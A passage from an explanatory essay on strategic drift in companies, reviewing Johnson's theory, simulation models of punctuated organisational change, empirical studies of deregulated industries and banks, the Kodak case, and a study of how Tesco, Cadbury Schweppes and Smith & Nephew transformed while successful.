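If the firm had acted after year six, it would have needed to move 7 units. By the end of year ten, it needs to move 19. The two years of hidden drift after year six added 4 units and the two years of flux that followed added 8, so in this case most of the extra distance built up after everyone knew there was a problem.

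In years six to eight, the firm was also changing 50% faster than it ever had before, so its managers could truthfully have said that they had never worked so hard to keep up.

The managers also had some reason to wait. If the environment had slowed to 2 units a year again after year six, the firm could have closed the gap in two years by continuing at 3. A manager who believed the acceleration was temporary would have seen no need for an upheaval, and at the end of year six only one year of evidence contradicted that belief.

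Real strategies do not lie along a single line, and the numbers would change if flux were shorter or the environment slowed down. The illustration also assumes that a firm that had been moving 3 units a year can move 19. Radical change removes the limit of 3, because the paradigm imposed it, but a firm that changes so much at once also loses much of what it knew how to do.

### Sastry's simulation of punctuated change

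The management researcher Anjali Sastry studied what happens to a firm after such a change, using a theory that Michael Tushman and Elaine Romanelli published in 1985. They thought that organisations go through long periods of convergence, in which they get better at carrying out their existing strategy, and short bursts of reorientation, in which they change their strategy, structure, controls and distribution of power together. This pattern is called punctuated change, and a reorientation is roughly what Johnson means by radical change.

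Tushman and Romanelli set out their theory in words. Sastry (1997), in *Problems and Paradoxes in a Model of Punctuated Organizational Change*, turned it into equations, ran them on a computer, and found that the theory's assumptions did not produce the pattern it described. Repenning (1999), in *A Simulation-Based Approach to Understanding the Dynamics of Innovation Implementation*, uses her result to illustrate that people, including researchers, are very bad at working out in their heads how even a simple system will behave when its parts affect one another.

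Pala and Vennix's *Dynamics of Organizational Change* describes the model in detail. It represents a firm's strategy and the strategy its environment requires as numbers on the same scale. The strategy's "appropriateness" is greater when the two numbers are closer. Performance depends on appropriateness multiplied by competence, which is how efficiently the firm carries out its work. A firm with a perfectly suitable strategy can therefore perform badly if its staff have not yet learned to carry it out.

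Competence depends in turn on inertia, the firm's resistance to anything beyond incremental change. Inertia grows as people learn their jobs and absorb the firm's way of doing things, making the firm more competent but less able to change. When managers see performance fall short of what they want, pressure to change builds. The firm reorients if the pressure is high enough and it can still change.

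These variables affect one another in loops. In a balancing loop, a change sets off effects that counteract it. Here, poor performance creates pressure, which leads to a new strategy that fits better, and performance recovers. If this were the only loop, a simulated firm would fall behind, reorient and settle down again, much as the theory says.

The other loops are reinforcing, meaning that a change sets off effects that increase it. The longer a firm keeps the same strategy, the more inertia it has and the harder it is for the firm to change. Once the firm does reorient, its inertia drops, which makes another reorientation easier. Its competence also drops, which lowers performance and creates pressure to reorient again.

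Sastry found that, under a wide range of conditions, simulated firms that reoriented went past the best strategy and kept changing until they collapsed. Even a firm whose strategy already suited its environment perfectly could collapse this way if it had little inertia. It performed poorly because its staff were still inexperienced, and its managers responded by changing the strategy, which made the staff even less competent. Research on real organisations gives some reason to take this danger seriously. *Resetting the Clock* (Amburgey, Kelly and Barnett, 1993) found that change immediately raised the risk of failure among 1,011 Finnish newspapers.

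### Two rules for stopping

Sastry added two rules to the theory to prevent these collapses. Under the first, managers decide whether to change the strategy, and by how much, based on how well it fits the environment. If performance is poor but the strategy fits, they leave it alone. The second rule gives the firm time to rebuild its competence by imposing a trial period after each reorientation, during which managers make no further change and do not judge the new strategy by its results. Sastry found that the trial period was necessary in turbulent environments, where firms that changed whenever outside events seemed to demand it never had time to build competence.

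Pala and Vennix dispute part of this. They argue that Tushman and Romanelli's theory already described managers as responding to fit, so Sastry had not found a gap there. They also argue that learning and coordination produce both inertia and competence, rather than inertia causing competence, so a young firm with little inertia need not be caught in endless reorientation. And they doubt that a single number can represent a strategy. If a firm uses technology A and the environment requires technology B, it is hard to say what subtracting one from the other would mean. The same objection applies to the illustration above.

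In their own model, Pala and Vennix cut a firm's fit with its environment by half. A young firm soon changed and recovered. An old firm with moderate inertia did nothing until they added a rule that a long-lasting shortfall in performance creates extra pressure. An old firm with high inertia waited much longer, and by then was under so much pressure that it chose an unsuitable strategy and did not survive. Pala and Vennix had built in the assumption, taken from earlier research on how organisations respond to threats, that managers under pressure consult fewer sources and think less critically. The simulation therefore cannot confirm that assumption, but it does show how a long delay could lead to a bad choice.

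Sastry's first rule would be hard for Johnson's managers to follow, because managers in a real firm have to judge fit through their own paradigm, while those in the simulation can be given a measure of it. Her second rule tells managers to ignore poor results for a while, and they may go on ignoring them after the new strategy has had a fair trial, so it would help to fix the length of the trial in advance. A firm can also fall behind again while it waits if its environment is changing quickly. If the firm in the illustration caught up in year eleven and then stood still for a year, it would be 5 units behind again.

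### Planning before results fall

Firms in Sastry's model reorient only after their performance has suffered. Schurer and Hovmand, in *The Role of Proactive Strategic Planning in Punctuated Organizational Change* (2009), revised the model so that a firm could also act on a forecast. The simulated firm uses past trends to estimate which strategy the environment will require some quarters ahead and what its own strategy will be by then. If it expects a gap between the two, pressure to change starts building immediately, even if its current results are good. Schurer and Hovmand could vary the weight the firm gave to the forecast, from none to so much that it ignored its current performance.

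Over 40 simulated quarters (ten years), firms that planned made changes sooner and more often than firms that did not, and performed better on average. They did better still if they could forecast reliably further ahead. But planning worked very poorly in environments that changed erratically or very often, because past trends were then a bad guide to the future.

In the illustration, too, managers forecasting from past trends at the end of year five would have expected another 2 units of movement, when 5 were coming. Planning could have helped only from year six, once the acceleration had begun to show, and only if the managers accepted that it was real. They would then have had two years to act before the firm's results fell.

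## Evidence that firms drift, and disputes over it

Neither the history of one firm nor a simulation can show how common drift is. Researchers who collected data on many firms were mostly testing neighbouring theories, about inertia or punctuated change, but their results bear on four claims in Johnson's account:

- Success makes a firm persist with its strategy.
- Persistence harms the firm once its environment has changed.
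- Small changes do not add up to a transformation.
- It takes a crisis to bring a transformation about.

Any of these claims could be true without the others. There is good evidence that success makes firms more likely to persist with what they are doing. The evidence that persistence harms them is weaker than it first looks. The claims about small changes and crises are each true of some firms but not of firms in general.

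### Airlines and trucking firms after deregulation

In *The Paradox of Success*, Audia, Locke and Smith (2000) studied two American industries that lost their protection from competition at about the same time. From 1938 until October 1978, a federal board controlled airlines' prices and decided which companies could enter the business. Trucking firms worked under similar controls from 1935 until 1980. Before deregulation, airlines competed mostly by adding flights to existing routes and improving service. Afterwards, they could also gather passengers at hub airports or sell cheap flights with limited service.

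Audia and colleagues studied 25 airlines and 125 trucking firms over the five years before deregulation and the five years after. To measure past success, they averaged how far a firm's return on sales (profit as a share of revenue) stood above or below the middle of its industry. To measure persistence, they tracked seven ratios that describe how a firm operates, such as an airline's marketing expenses per mile or a trucking firm's average length of haul, over the five years after deregulation. The less each ratio varied, the higher the firm scored for persistence.

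In both industries, firms that had performed better before deregulation persisted more after it. An airline whose past performance was one standard deviation better tended to score .83 of a standard deviation higher on persistence, controlling for its size, its mix of business and any change of chief executive. The equivalent figure for trucking firms was .24. On top of these controls, past success explained a further 42% of the variation in persistence among airlines, but only 5% among trucking firms.

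Other researchers have found much the same in industries as different as furniture, radio and semiconductors. One team followed 450 Californian hospitals for 11 years and found that those performing well changed their strategies less often. The link between success and persistence therefore seems fairly general, though it was weak among trucking firms.

Audia and colleagues also found that performance fell more at the more persistent firms. The coefficient was −.82 for airlines and −.13 for trucking firms. The trucking result is borderline, because chance would produce a result that strong between 5% and 10% of the time if persistence made no difference.

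But the change in performance here is measured as a firm's results after deregulation minus its results before, so a firm that had been doing unusually well had further to fall. Some of its earlier success was presumably luck, which tends not to last. Since successful firms also persisted more, persistence and decline would be correlated even if persistence did no harm.

It would be fairer to compare firms that had been equally successful but had persisted to different degrees. The regressions do not do this, but the published correlations allow a rough check. Among trucking firms, persistence has a correlation of −.12 with change in performance and .25 with past success, and past success has a correlation of −.44 with change in performance. If we hold past success constant, the correlation between persistence and change in performance becomes

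(−.12 − (.25 × −.44)) / √((1 − .25²) × (1 − .44²)) ≈ −.01

which is practically nothing. The same sum for airlines gives about −.21, and with only 25 companies we could not tell that apart from chance. This check ignores size and the other controls, so it does not show that persistence was harmless. Audia and colleagues also cite studies of railways, savings and loan associations and liberal arts colleges in which organisations that kept their old strategies after an upheaval did worse. Still, their own figures from the two industries add less to that case than the coefficients suggest.

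The measure of persistence has problems too. It would count an airline as persistent if it rebuilt its routes within months of deregulation and then kept them, and as flexible if it kept switching plans. Some of the ratios, such as how full the planes were, depend on customers as well as managers. The sample also leaves out most of the failures, since it includes only airlines that held certificates throughout the ten years and trucking firms with data for at least nine of them. The missing firms may have persisted until they failed, or they may have changed too rashly.

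### Momentum and the risk of change

In *Organizational Inertia and Momentum*, Kelly and Amburgey (1991) followed 136 airlines between 1962 and 1985, including airlines that failed. They counted four kinds of strategic change: widening what an airline carried, for example by adding freight to a passenger business; narrowing what it carried; diversifying by buying other companies; and selling subsidiaries.

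Three of these four kinds of change became less likely after airlines were deregulated. When Kelly and Amburgey controlled for each airline's earlier changes, only the drop in buying and selling subsidiaries remained. They suggest that airlines were putting their money back into flying, where there were new opportunities. They also admit that their four categories miss hub airports, frequent-flyer programmes and complicated fares, all of which spread after deregulation. An airline could therefore have changed a good deal without their count showing it.

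Kelly and Amburgey's clearest result was that airlines that had made one kind of change were more likely to make the same kind again, and usually less likely to make a different kind. The management researchers Danny Miller and Peter Friesen had called this momentum, the tendency of organisations to extend their existing structures and ways of making strategy, "adhering to previous directions of evolution". Kelly and Amburgey add that a change that looks like a sharp break may in fact continue the firm's earlier direction. Foster Brothers' move into fashion would be a good example.

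Michael Hannan and John Freeman, who developed the best-known theory of organisational inertia, predicted that changing an organisation's core features would raise its risk of failure. Kelly and Amburgey also looked at 62 airline failures and found no such effect. Since change did raise the risk among Finnish newspapers, the danger seems to vary between industries, and a manager's hesitation to change may be reasonable in some of them but not others.

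### A simulated phone company

Audia and colleagues could not tell from company records what managers were thinking, so they also ran an experiment. Each of 168 final-year university students played the founder of a mobile phone company for 13 simulated years. The company began with 7% of its regional market, and the students aimed for 25%. For the first eight years the market grew quickly, and the effective strategy was to buy licences and radio capacity and keep increasing spending on advertising and sales staff. Then the government let companies compete across regions, growth slowed, and cutting prices and forming alliances became more effective.

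The experimenters gave some students better advice at the start, which made them more successful. After the rules changed, these students were more likely to go on expanding their advertising and sales staff (a coefficient of .40). Students who did so had larger falls in profit (−.74). The fall in profit is weak evidence about real markets, because the designers wrote the formulas that made the old strategy fail. The link between success and persistence is also in doubt, since the successful students had received more detailed advice about the old strategy and may have stuck to it partly because someone had told them it would work.

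The students' beliefs are more informative. Successful students were more satisfied, more confident in advertising and sales staff, and surer of their own ability, and they aimed for a larger market share. When Audia and colleagues controlled for these attitudes and for the information students requested, success no longer had a clear effect on persistence, and its coefficient fell from .40 to .12.

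Students could spend $25,000 of the company's money on a piece of information, such as the views of industry executives who had supported Mr Douglas's ideas in the past or of executives who had questioned his judgment. Successful students bought about as much information as the others, but less of it from the critics. The difference was modest (a correlation of −.18), and students in general rarely consulted critics, averaging a little over one request each in the last five years. Those who did consult them persisted less with the old strategy, after the researchers controlled for everything else they measured.

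At the end, Audia and colleagues asked the students whether the regulator had recently made decisions that affected the whole industry. The average answer was 5.3 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7, so most students had noticed the change. But their answers were unrelated to how much they persisted. This closely resembles Johnson's objection to Quinn, that executives can receive news without acting on it. It also suggests that some of this behaviour can occur without a cultural web. The students had no directors' corridor, no stories of past deals and no colleagues, but success still made them stick to a strategy that no longer worked.

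### Whether small changes add up

Romanelli and Tushman, like Johnson, doubted that small changes could transform a firm. They tested their theory of punctuated change on American makers of minicomputers, the mid-sized business computers of the time. In *Organizational Transformation as Punctuated Equilibrium* (1994), they found that a large majority of transformations happened quickly, with most or all of a company's activities changing together. Small changes in strategy, structure and the distribution of power did not accumulate into transformations.

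The minicomputer industry moved so fast that a company that changed slowly may not have survived long enough to finish. Wischnevsky and Damanpour (2005), in *Punctuated Equilibrium Model of Organizational Transformation*, therefore repeated the test in a calmer industry, using 50 American bank holding companies between 1975 and 1995. Some banks transformed themselves in a burst, but it was also common for a bank to transform without one. They point out that only the minicomputer study had already tested, on a large sample over time, the theory's central claim that small changes never add up to a transformation. That study supported the claim, but the bank study contradicted it.

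Case studies also count against it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Rhythm of Change* describes a large telecommunications company that was losing money and market share. New leaders cut a quarter of the workforce and restructured the company three times in three years. A researcher followed 117 change projects there. About one in five of the large ones, which senior managers had launched, clearly succeeded, compared with about four in five of the smaller ones launched by middle managers. According to the article, the smaller projects kept the company going long after the new leaders had left.

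That comparison makes small projects look somewhat better than they are, because modest goals are easier to meet. A firm could complete all its small projects and still be heading the wrong way, as Sainsbury's may have been when it was enlarging its stores. But the comparison still suggests that managers who have given up on small changes shouldn't assume a large one will work.

The same article reports that McGill University, in Montreal, went from 1829 to 1980 without anything like a revolution, while its staff constantly revised courses and research. McGill's basic purpose, teaching and research, stayed the same, so it may never have needed a transformation. Hewlett-Packard is a better counterexample because it changed from an instrument maker into a computer company through a long series of new products, without abruptly remaking itself.

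Whether small changes add up probably depends on what kind they are. Changes that each extend the old strategy, as most of Foster Brothers' did, will only carry it further. But if some changes take the firm into a business that works differently, managers may find after ten years that their old beliefs describe only a small part of the company. Romanelli and Tushman's finding fits firms that made only the first kind of change, but it doesn't rule out that the second kind can add up.

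### What triggers a transformation

Studies of large samples give little support to Johnson's view that fundamental change usually takes a crisis. Romanelli and Tushman found that major changes in the environment and the arrival of a new chief executive influenced transformations, but they did not report falling performance as an influence. In the banks that Wischnevsky and Damanpour studied, a severe fall in performance made a transformation less likely. A burst of change was more likely after a major shift in regulation or when a bank appointed a chief executive from outside.

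A few explanations could reconcile this with Johnson. The crisis may work indirectly, with a board dismissing the chief executive after bad results and an outsider then making the changes. A statistical analysis might attribute those changes to the newcomer, even though the crisis led to the appointment. A bank in severe trouble may also lack the money to transform itself, or its managers may respond with cuts, as many managers do during flux. Or a rival may buy the bank before its managers make any changes.

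Even so, the results suggest that Johnson's account is incomplete, because a crisis does not reliably cause radical change and may use up the resources the firm needs for it. Radical change does not reliably rescue a firm either. Wischnevsky and Damanpour found that banks that transformed themselves rapidly did not perform significantly better or worse afterwards.

Volkswagen shows how a new chief executive can matter. In the 1960s, many of its middle managers thought the company relied too heavily on one car, the Beetle, and they lobbied for years without success. When a new chief executive arrived who knew the industry well, the company quickly began making front-wheel-drive, water-cooled cars. The company already had the ideas but had lacked someone with the power to act on them. The younger managers at Johnson's regional newspaper were in a similar position, but Volkswagen's managers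 eventually got their way.

Some firms have changed course after only minor trouble. Sam Steinberg, a Canadian grocer, had eight stores in 1933 when one of them began losing $125 a week. He closed it on a Friday evening, turned it into a self-service store, cut its prices by 15–20% and reopened on Monday. When that worked, he converted the others. Large companies have also transformed themselves while doing well. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Achieving Successful Strategic Transformation* identifies three in Britain, including Tesco, that did so over 20 years of strong results.

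### Firms that change all the time

Shona Brown, a consultant at McKinsey, and Kathleen Eisenhardt, a management professor at Stanford, thought that many firms did not follow the pattern of long calm and sudden upheaval. *The Art of Continuous Change* (1997) studied business units in six computer companies between 1993 and 1995, when the internet, multimedia and new processors were arriving together. Brown and Eisenhardt conducted 81 interviews. Three of the units had a successful range of products in development, with over 90% of projects on schedule and on time to reach the market, and the other three did not.

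In the successful units, managers set clear priorities and responsibilities but left the design of each product almost entirely to its developers, who talked to one another often. These units explored possible futures at low cost, using experimental products, alliances with other companies, and futurists. They also replaced products at regular intervals. One company, which Brown and Eisenhardt call Titan, moved its staff on to a new project every 18 months. Another, Midas, once broke its 24-month schedule to rush out an extra product in response to a competitor. This delayed the main product and confused the sales staff, and Midas's managers vowed not to do it again.

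The weaker units mostly lacked these habits. Two relied on planning for the future, and the third simply reacted to events. At a company called Saturn, two projects had been running for 15 years, and managers said they had no formal way to stop them. Managers in the weaker units described themselves as "following", "reacting" and "drifting".

Brown and Eisenhardt concluded that the successful units were changing in a third way, neither incremental nor radical, that theories of punctuated change leave out. The units' cheap experiments look a lot like the small probes that Quinn recommended. Their regular intervals are less like the practice of Quinn's executives, who waited for the right moment. A firm that reviews its products every 18 months reconsiders what it is doing even if its managers have not noticed a crisis or do not agree that there is one.

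Johnson could reply that a firm can keep releasing new products without changing its paradigm, as Foster Brothers did when it sold new clothes every season. A computer company might replace every product on time and still assume, for example, that customers will always want to buy their computers from the company that writes the software. Three years is also a short time in which to see a paradigm go out of date. Brown and Eisenhardt judged success mainly by whether projects were on time and free of the problems their informants had named, which is a good test of product development but a weaker test of whether the strategy was right.

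They also dropped three middling companies to compare the extremes, and they give no figures for how common firms like Titan are. Their study still refutes the idea that every firm must alternate between small steps and upheaval. It doesn't show whether an ordinary retailer could work this way, because a computer company has a natural chance to start again each time it launches a product.

### Whether anyone can spot drift in advance

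All this evidence is open to the objection that it relies on hindsight. Writers on management praise a firm's focus if it keeps its strategy and prospers, but say it drifted if it keeps its strategy and fails. If we can tell the two apart only by the outcome, then "drift" just means persistence that ended badly, and it cannot explain why a firm failed.

The studies of deregulation avoid part of this problem because Congress set the date of the change, so researchers did not have to infer it from which firms failed. But deregulation is sudden and public. Johnson was mostly concerned with gradual changes that managers can plausibly dismiss, and Audia and colleagues accept that their findings may not apply to industries where change is continuous and unexpected. So the best statistical evidence concerns the kind of change that is easiest to date, and there is much less of it for the slow change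 that gave strategic drift its name.

Brown and Eisenhardt compared how each unit worked during their study with how it performed afterwards. One company, NewWave, was growing fast when they visited, and its managers rated its performance at 9 out of 10. But it planned for the future without trying anything out, and its projects were in disarray. Its growth later fell well below expectations and it lost money. An observer could have seen in 1995 that NewWave had a problem, even though its results were good. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, and the researchers knew how the companies had done by the time they published, but this is at least the right kind of evidence.

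In a better test, researchers would name the drifting firms in an industry while those firms were still profitable, then wait to see whether their profits fell. They would need a measure of fit other than profit, such as what customers say they want and cannot get. Motorola would have scored badly on that measure in its best years.

A related complaint is that the lesson of a case depends heavily on where the historian ends the story and whose side gets told. *The limits of the narratives of strategy* shows this with a history of British music shops. The newsagent WHSmith was losing business at its railway bookstalls in the 1950s and cut them from 944 in 1951 to 376 by 1961. It looked for something else to sell and had opened 86 record departments by September 1965. A history that stops in the 1980s is about large chains adapting and small shops failing to. But the big music chains later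 collapsed, while some small shops survived by selling second-hand records or particular genres.

The article also argues that many of the small shops that closed had not misunderstood anything and kept making choices, but no choice open to them would have saved the business. It compares them to a chess player in zugzwang, who has to move although every move makes the position worse. It lists an early edition of Johnson's textbook among the works that it says wrongly assume a firm can always find the right strategy.

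This is a fair criticism of anyone who judges a strategy by how things stood when the account ended. It applies less to what Johnson reports about how managers handled evidence. Later events in menswear can't change whether Foster Brothers' managers reinterpreted their market research at the time. But to call their behaviour drift, Johnson also has to claim that a better course was open to them, which is harder to establish.

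### Kodak

Kodak is probably the most famous company accused of drift, and it illustrates this difficulty. One of its engineers, Steven Sasson, built a digital camera in 1975. The company filed for bankruptcy in January 2012, after digital cameras and then phones had destroyed most of the demand for film. In the popular version, managers who had grown up with film could not imagine photography without it and ignored the company's own invention until it was too late.

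Willy Shih, who ran Kodak's consumer digital business from 1997 to 2003, disagrees. He argues that Kodak's managers saw digital photography coming, and that their real problem was that digital could not replace the profits from film. Colour film is very hard to make, so Kodak had few competitors and could charge high prices. Digital cameras use electronic parts that many companies can buy, so dozens of firms could enter the market and push down prices.

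As an invented example, suppose a film customer brought in $10 of profit a year and a digital customer $2. Kodak might have won more digital customers by moving early, but no strategy in photography would have brought back the $10. It would then have made sense to keep selling film for as long as people bought it. From outside, this would look just like drift, with a company making modest changes while its main market disappeared, even though the managers would have understood their situation correctly.

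Kodak's conduct partly fits Shih's view. It spent heavily on digital technology and was among the leading sellers of digital cameras in the United States in the mid-2000s, which suggests it was not in denial. But after Kodak bought Ofoto, an early photo-sharing website, in 2001, it used the site largely to get people to order prints. That seems closer to Johnson's account, with managers accepting the new technology but interpreting it through an old belief that people want their photographs on paper.

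Fujifilm, Kodak's Japanese rival, lost the same film market and survived, partly by using its knowledge of chemistry to make materials for flat screens and to expand in healthcare. A film company therefore had profitable options, though most were outside photography. This does not prove that Kodak could have done the same, and a company that had copied Fujifilm and failed would now be criticized for losing focus. But it does raise a question about Shih's account. Kodak's managers may have been right that no business in photography would be as profitable as film, but they may also have assumed that Kodak had to be a photography company.

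## How some firms change before a crisis

Johnson describes several ways to interrupt drift, each of which acts on a different part of the process. One is to state the beliefs that managers take for granted. If Kodak's managers did assume that Kodak had to be a photography company, they could hardly have debated that assumption until somebody stated it. Outsiders can also interpret the same evidence differently, an alarming threat can restore the pressure that good results remove, and symbolic acts change what staff do every day.

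### Stating what managers take for granted

Johnson recommends the culture audit as a remedy for drift as well as a way to study firms. He argues that managers cannot challenge a belief they have never made explicit, and that debates about strategy may not reveal it. Managers at the regional newspaper he describes could have compared five plans for winning back readers without asking whether readers would keep paying for news.

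An audit can also show managers what stands in the way of a change. If the control systems measure only costs, for example, the board can start measuring customer service. Johnson points out that this both tracks the new strategy and shows staff that the firm's priorities have changed.

But Argyris and Schön found that stating a belief is often not enough to change it. Foster Brothers' managers also did their audit after profits had fallen, so their case cannot show that an earlier audit would have helped. Still, an audit is cheap, and it might be easier to do honestly in a good year, when nobody is looking for someone to blame.

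### Bringing in other beliefs

For Johnson, an outsider is either someone who joins from elsewhere, such as a new chief executive, or someone who already works in the firm but does not belong, by origin or inclination, to its main culture. Outsiders see the firm afresh and have fewer ties to its powerful groups. Newcomers may also bring a paradigm from their last employer, so their view of the firm is not always better.

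Many firms make little use of the outsiders they have. Johnson complains that boards too rarely encourage non-executive directors, who do not manage the firm, to question its shared assumptions. Consultants may adjust their advice to fit those assumptions because they think nobody will act on it otherwise. Boards approve of strategy training for middle managers but say they are too busy to take it themselves.

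Outsiders therefore need enough standing to keep their position when they are unwelcome. Those who joined Foster Brothers to make it more fashionable soon left, but a consultant who later worked with a small group of its executives had more effect. Johnson reports that the consultant insisted on calling the chief executive by his first name and publicly snubbed the buying executives, which an ordinary employee probably could not have got away with.

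### Creating pressure to change

An executive who sees trouble coming while profits are good has to find another reason for colleagues to act. Johnson cites evidence that some chief executives "fabricate" or "enhance" such a reason. They may make the firm's internal figures look worse than they are, or exaggerate an outside threat. They may also remove members of the old guard, or openly side with younger managers who want larger changes.

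Inventing a threat might work once, but managers who discover that the emergency was exaggerated will have good reason to doubt the next warning, even if it is true. The chief executive also has to be right about where the market is going, because colleagues who have been given false figures cannot check the forecast. It would be safer to publicise a true figure that already looks bad, such as the number of people who leave the shops without buying anything. Johnson himself warns that political manoeuvres can backfire unless people in the firm also see a chance to contribute to its recovery.

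### Changing the daily routine

The people trying to change Foster Brothers used argument and evidence, but these achieved little. They then made staff in the new shops wear badges with their first names. When that did not change enough, they made staff wear the clothes the new shops sold. This had a powerful effect, which one of the executives admitted they had not expected: "you see, they had to wear the new strategy".

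A plausible reason is that it is harder to despise clothes you wear all day in front of customers. People at Foster Brothers had thought of their stock as "yobos uniforms" for undemanding customers, and a shop assistant could hear a presentation about fashion and still think so.

Johnson thinks symbolic acts work because they are ordinary but stand for something larger. They appeal to people's feelings, and people retell them. He quotes a Procter & Gamble manager who was driven 300 miles through Tennessee over one 34-cent bar of soap. The manager said that after that, nobody needs a 200-page manual to know that the company takes quality seriously.

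Johnson also sees the vagueness of symbolic acts as an advantage, because it lets people commit to a change without examining it too closely. But staff can commit to a bad strategy just as easily, so vagueness helps only if managers have chosen a good one by other means.

### A search among 215 companies

Foster Brothers did all this after its profits had collapsed. Johnson and two other business school professors, George Yip and Manuel Hensmans, later looked for firms that had changed while they were doing well. They reported the results in MIT Sloan Management Review in 2012.

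The researchers compared the results of 215 of Britain's largest public companies from 1984 to 2003 with those of their British and international peers. They used five measures: profit margin, cash flow relative to operating revenue, and returns on shareholders' funds, on total assets and on capital employed (roughly, the long-term money invested in the business). As Yip explained in an article for Rotterdam School of Management (2014), they set a frontier for each industry from the best results that any firm had achieved in any year, then measured how far each company fell short of it. This let them rank companies that did well on different measures. Only 28 of the 215, or 13%, were consistently superior.

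The researchers then built a 20-year timeline of events for each company. Most had not needed to change their strategy much, often because their markets were fairly safe. Only four had performed well throughout and transformed themselves: Tesco, Cadbury Schweppes (confectionery and soft drinks), Smith & Nephew (medical devices) and the oil company BP. The researchers dropped BP, apparently because they did not expect to get enough access to it, Cynthia Montgomery of Harvard Business School writes in *Strategic Change without Tears*, her strategy+business review of their 2013 book on the study.

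That left three companies. The researchers matched each with one in a similar industry that had been successful but had changed less: Tesco with Sainsbury's, Cadbury Schweppes with Unilever, and Smith & Nephew with SSL International. They interviewed 46 current and former chairmen, chief executives and other senior managers about events going back up to 40 years.

### Tesco against Sainsbury's

In each of the three transformed companies, the researchers found two groups of senior managers. The more senior group concentrated on what the company already did well. The other group, usually younger but still senior, worked on alternatives. Its members often saw drift coming, made plans privately and waited for an event that would let them act. Eventually they became the new leaders.

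Tesco's founder, Jack Cohen, ran the company by personal command, on the principle "pile it high, sell it cheap". In the 1960s a second group of managers began pushing for more modern logistics and operations. More people from outside the family joined this group during the 1970s, and the two sides fought openly in the boardroom.

The second group got its chance in June 1977, when Tesco cut prices across the board in a campaign called Operation Checkout. The directors had approved it as a narrow operational measure, and Ian MacLaurin, one of the newer managers, led it. The campaign was so hard to manage that it almost destroyed the company. The old guard could not cope and handed control of strategy to MacLaurin and his colleague David Malpas, who had decided years earlier what they wanted to do. The researchers use the term "happy accident" for an unplanned event like this that ends up helping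 the change the second group wants.

Sainsbury's had clear values too, but according to MIT Sloan Management Review, one of them was that dissent is dangerous. The firm relied heavily on a chief executive widely regarded as an intuitive retailer. As it lost market share to Tesco, its managers dealt with each problem narrowly and did not change the business model. At Tesco, by contrast, Malpas described how a new idea rose through the firm as the boss at each level adopted it as his own scheme, and asked, "How the hell do you stop it?"

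The habit of open challenge was older at Cadbury, where the Quaker founders had valued candour. The 1969 merger with Schweppes strengthened it by bringing together two groups of managers who had little respect for each other; the Schweppes side called the Cadbury executives "choirboys".

Chris O'Donnell became chief executive of Smith & Nephew in 1997 and began pressing for a clearer strategy. By chance, the East Asian currency crisis struck at the same time and wiped out 40% of the company's profits in 18 months. O'Donnell ordered reviews that led the company to leave its smaller businesses and concentrate on medical markets, and most of his critics came to agree with him.

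All three companies chose their top leaders from inside. This seems to conflict with the study of American banks, in which a chief executive from outside made a burst of change more likely. But MacLaurin and Malpas were outsiders in Johnson's wider sense, because they worked at Tesco without sharing the founder's beliefs about the company. Whether leaders hold the old beliefs and have the power to act may matter more than where they come from.

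The researchers also found that dissent had to stop at some point. They advise leaders to let people argue and, once a decision is made, to expect everyone to support it.

### What the comparison can support

A reader named Stephen Thomas asked in a comment on the publisher's website whether any companies had followed the same approach and declined anyway. The study cannot show whether any did, because the researchers looked closely only at companies that had already passed the performance test. A company that went bankrupt after its two groups of managers fought for ten years would not appear in it. The matched companies do not provide such cases, because they were successful too.

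Three companies is also a very small sample, and Montgomery doubts some of the comparisons. Unilever was much larger and more diversified than Cadbury Schweppes. Tesco pulled ahead of Sainsbury's only in the later part of the period, possibly because of one charismatic chief executive, Terry Leahy. This explanation overlaps with the book's, since MacLaurin and Malpas had picked out Leahy as someone who would question the company's heritage, but one pair of supermarkets is too few to separate the two. Montgomery thinks the book works better as thoughtful commentary than as science, and she praises its advice on dissent and on developing a different kind of successor.

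Johnson's objection to Quinn applies to these interviews too, since managers who won an internal struggle may well remember having had a plan all along.

The accidents are the weakest evidence that firms can change without a crisis. Tesco nearly collapsed, and Smith & Nephew lost 40% of its profits. Cadbury Schweppes's main accident was a hostile takeover bid in 1987, which followed poor results in its American confectionery business. The choice of dates also makes Tesco look better. The researchers measured performance from 1984, seven years after Operation Checkout, so Tesco's 20 good years began after the event that had put its new leaders in charge.

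People also call an accident happy only once they know it turned out well. If Operation Checkout had ruined Tesco, a historian might have cited it as an example of the danger of a board letting ambitious managers experiment with prices.

It seems reasonable to conclude, more modestly, that a company can make better use of a crisis if it already has a worked-out alternative and senior people who believe in it. Such a company may also spend less time in flux. Both benefits are valuable, even if the company still needs a crisis to change.

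### How the three companies fared later

These companies would have been hard to pick out at the time. The book chapter *The Three Successful Transformers* (Hensmans, Johnson and Yip, 2013) notes that between 1992 and 1994 the *Financial Times* could describe all three as "stuck in the middle". Investors also could not learn much about a firm's future from a good record. *Measuring Long Term Superior Performance* (Yip, Devinney and Johnson, 2009) states that past performance had failed to signal how firms would weather the global financial crisis.

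Cadbury Schweppes split in two in 2008, and the American company Kraft bought Cadbury in 2010 for 50% more than its previous market value. The purchase could mean that Cadbury was valuable or that it was too small to survive alone. According to Montgomery, Tesco fell behind Sainsbury's for a time in the early 2010s. *Tesco lifts profit outlook as consumer confidence 'resilient'* (Armstrong, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Tesco held 27.8% of the British grocery market, far more than Sainsbury's. Tesco's sales growth had slowed to about 1%, from over 4% a year earlier, but it raised the lower end of its profit forecast.

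Smith & Nephew is still independent. In November 2026 it reported higher quarterly revenue but cut its forecast for the year, and was considering what to do with its orthopaedics business, according to dpa-AFX's *Smith & Nephew Q3 Revenues Rise, Cuts FY26 Outlook* (2026). The three firms have had mixed fortunes, but this is little evidence of whether their way of changing worked between 1984 and 2003.

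### Four functions that interrupt drift

The evidence suggests that four functions help to interrupt drift, and a firm could perform each of them in several ways.

Managers need to write down their assumptions about their market, preferably along with the evidence that would change their minds. Otherwise they can reinterpret almost any result to fit those assumptions.

**Outsiders with standing.** Someone who does not share those beliefs has to be able to say so and remain at the firm. Hiring such people is not enough if the firm can ignore them or wait for them to leave.

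**Organised internal dissent.** A group of dissenting senior managers can prepare a new strategy as well as point out, as a lone critic could, that the current one is failing. Tesco had such a group for over a decade before it needed one. This is the study's best-supported finding, though the evidence comes from only three companies.

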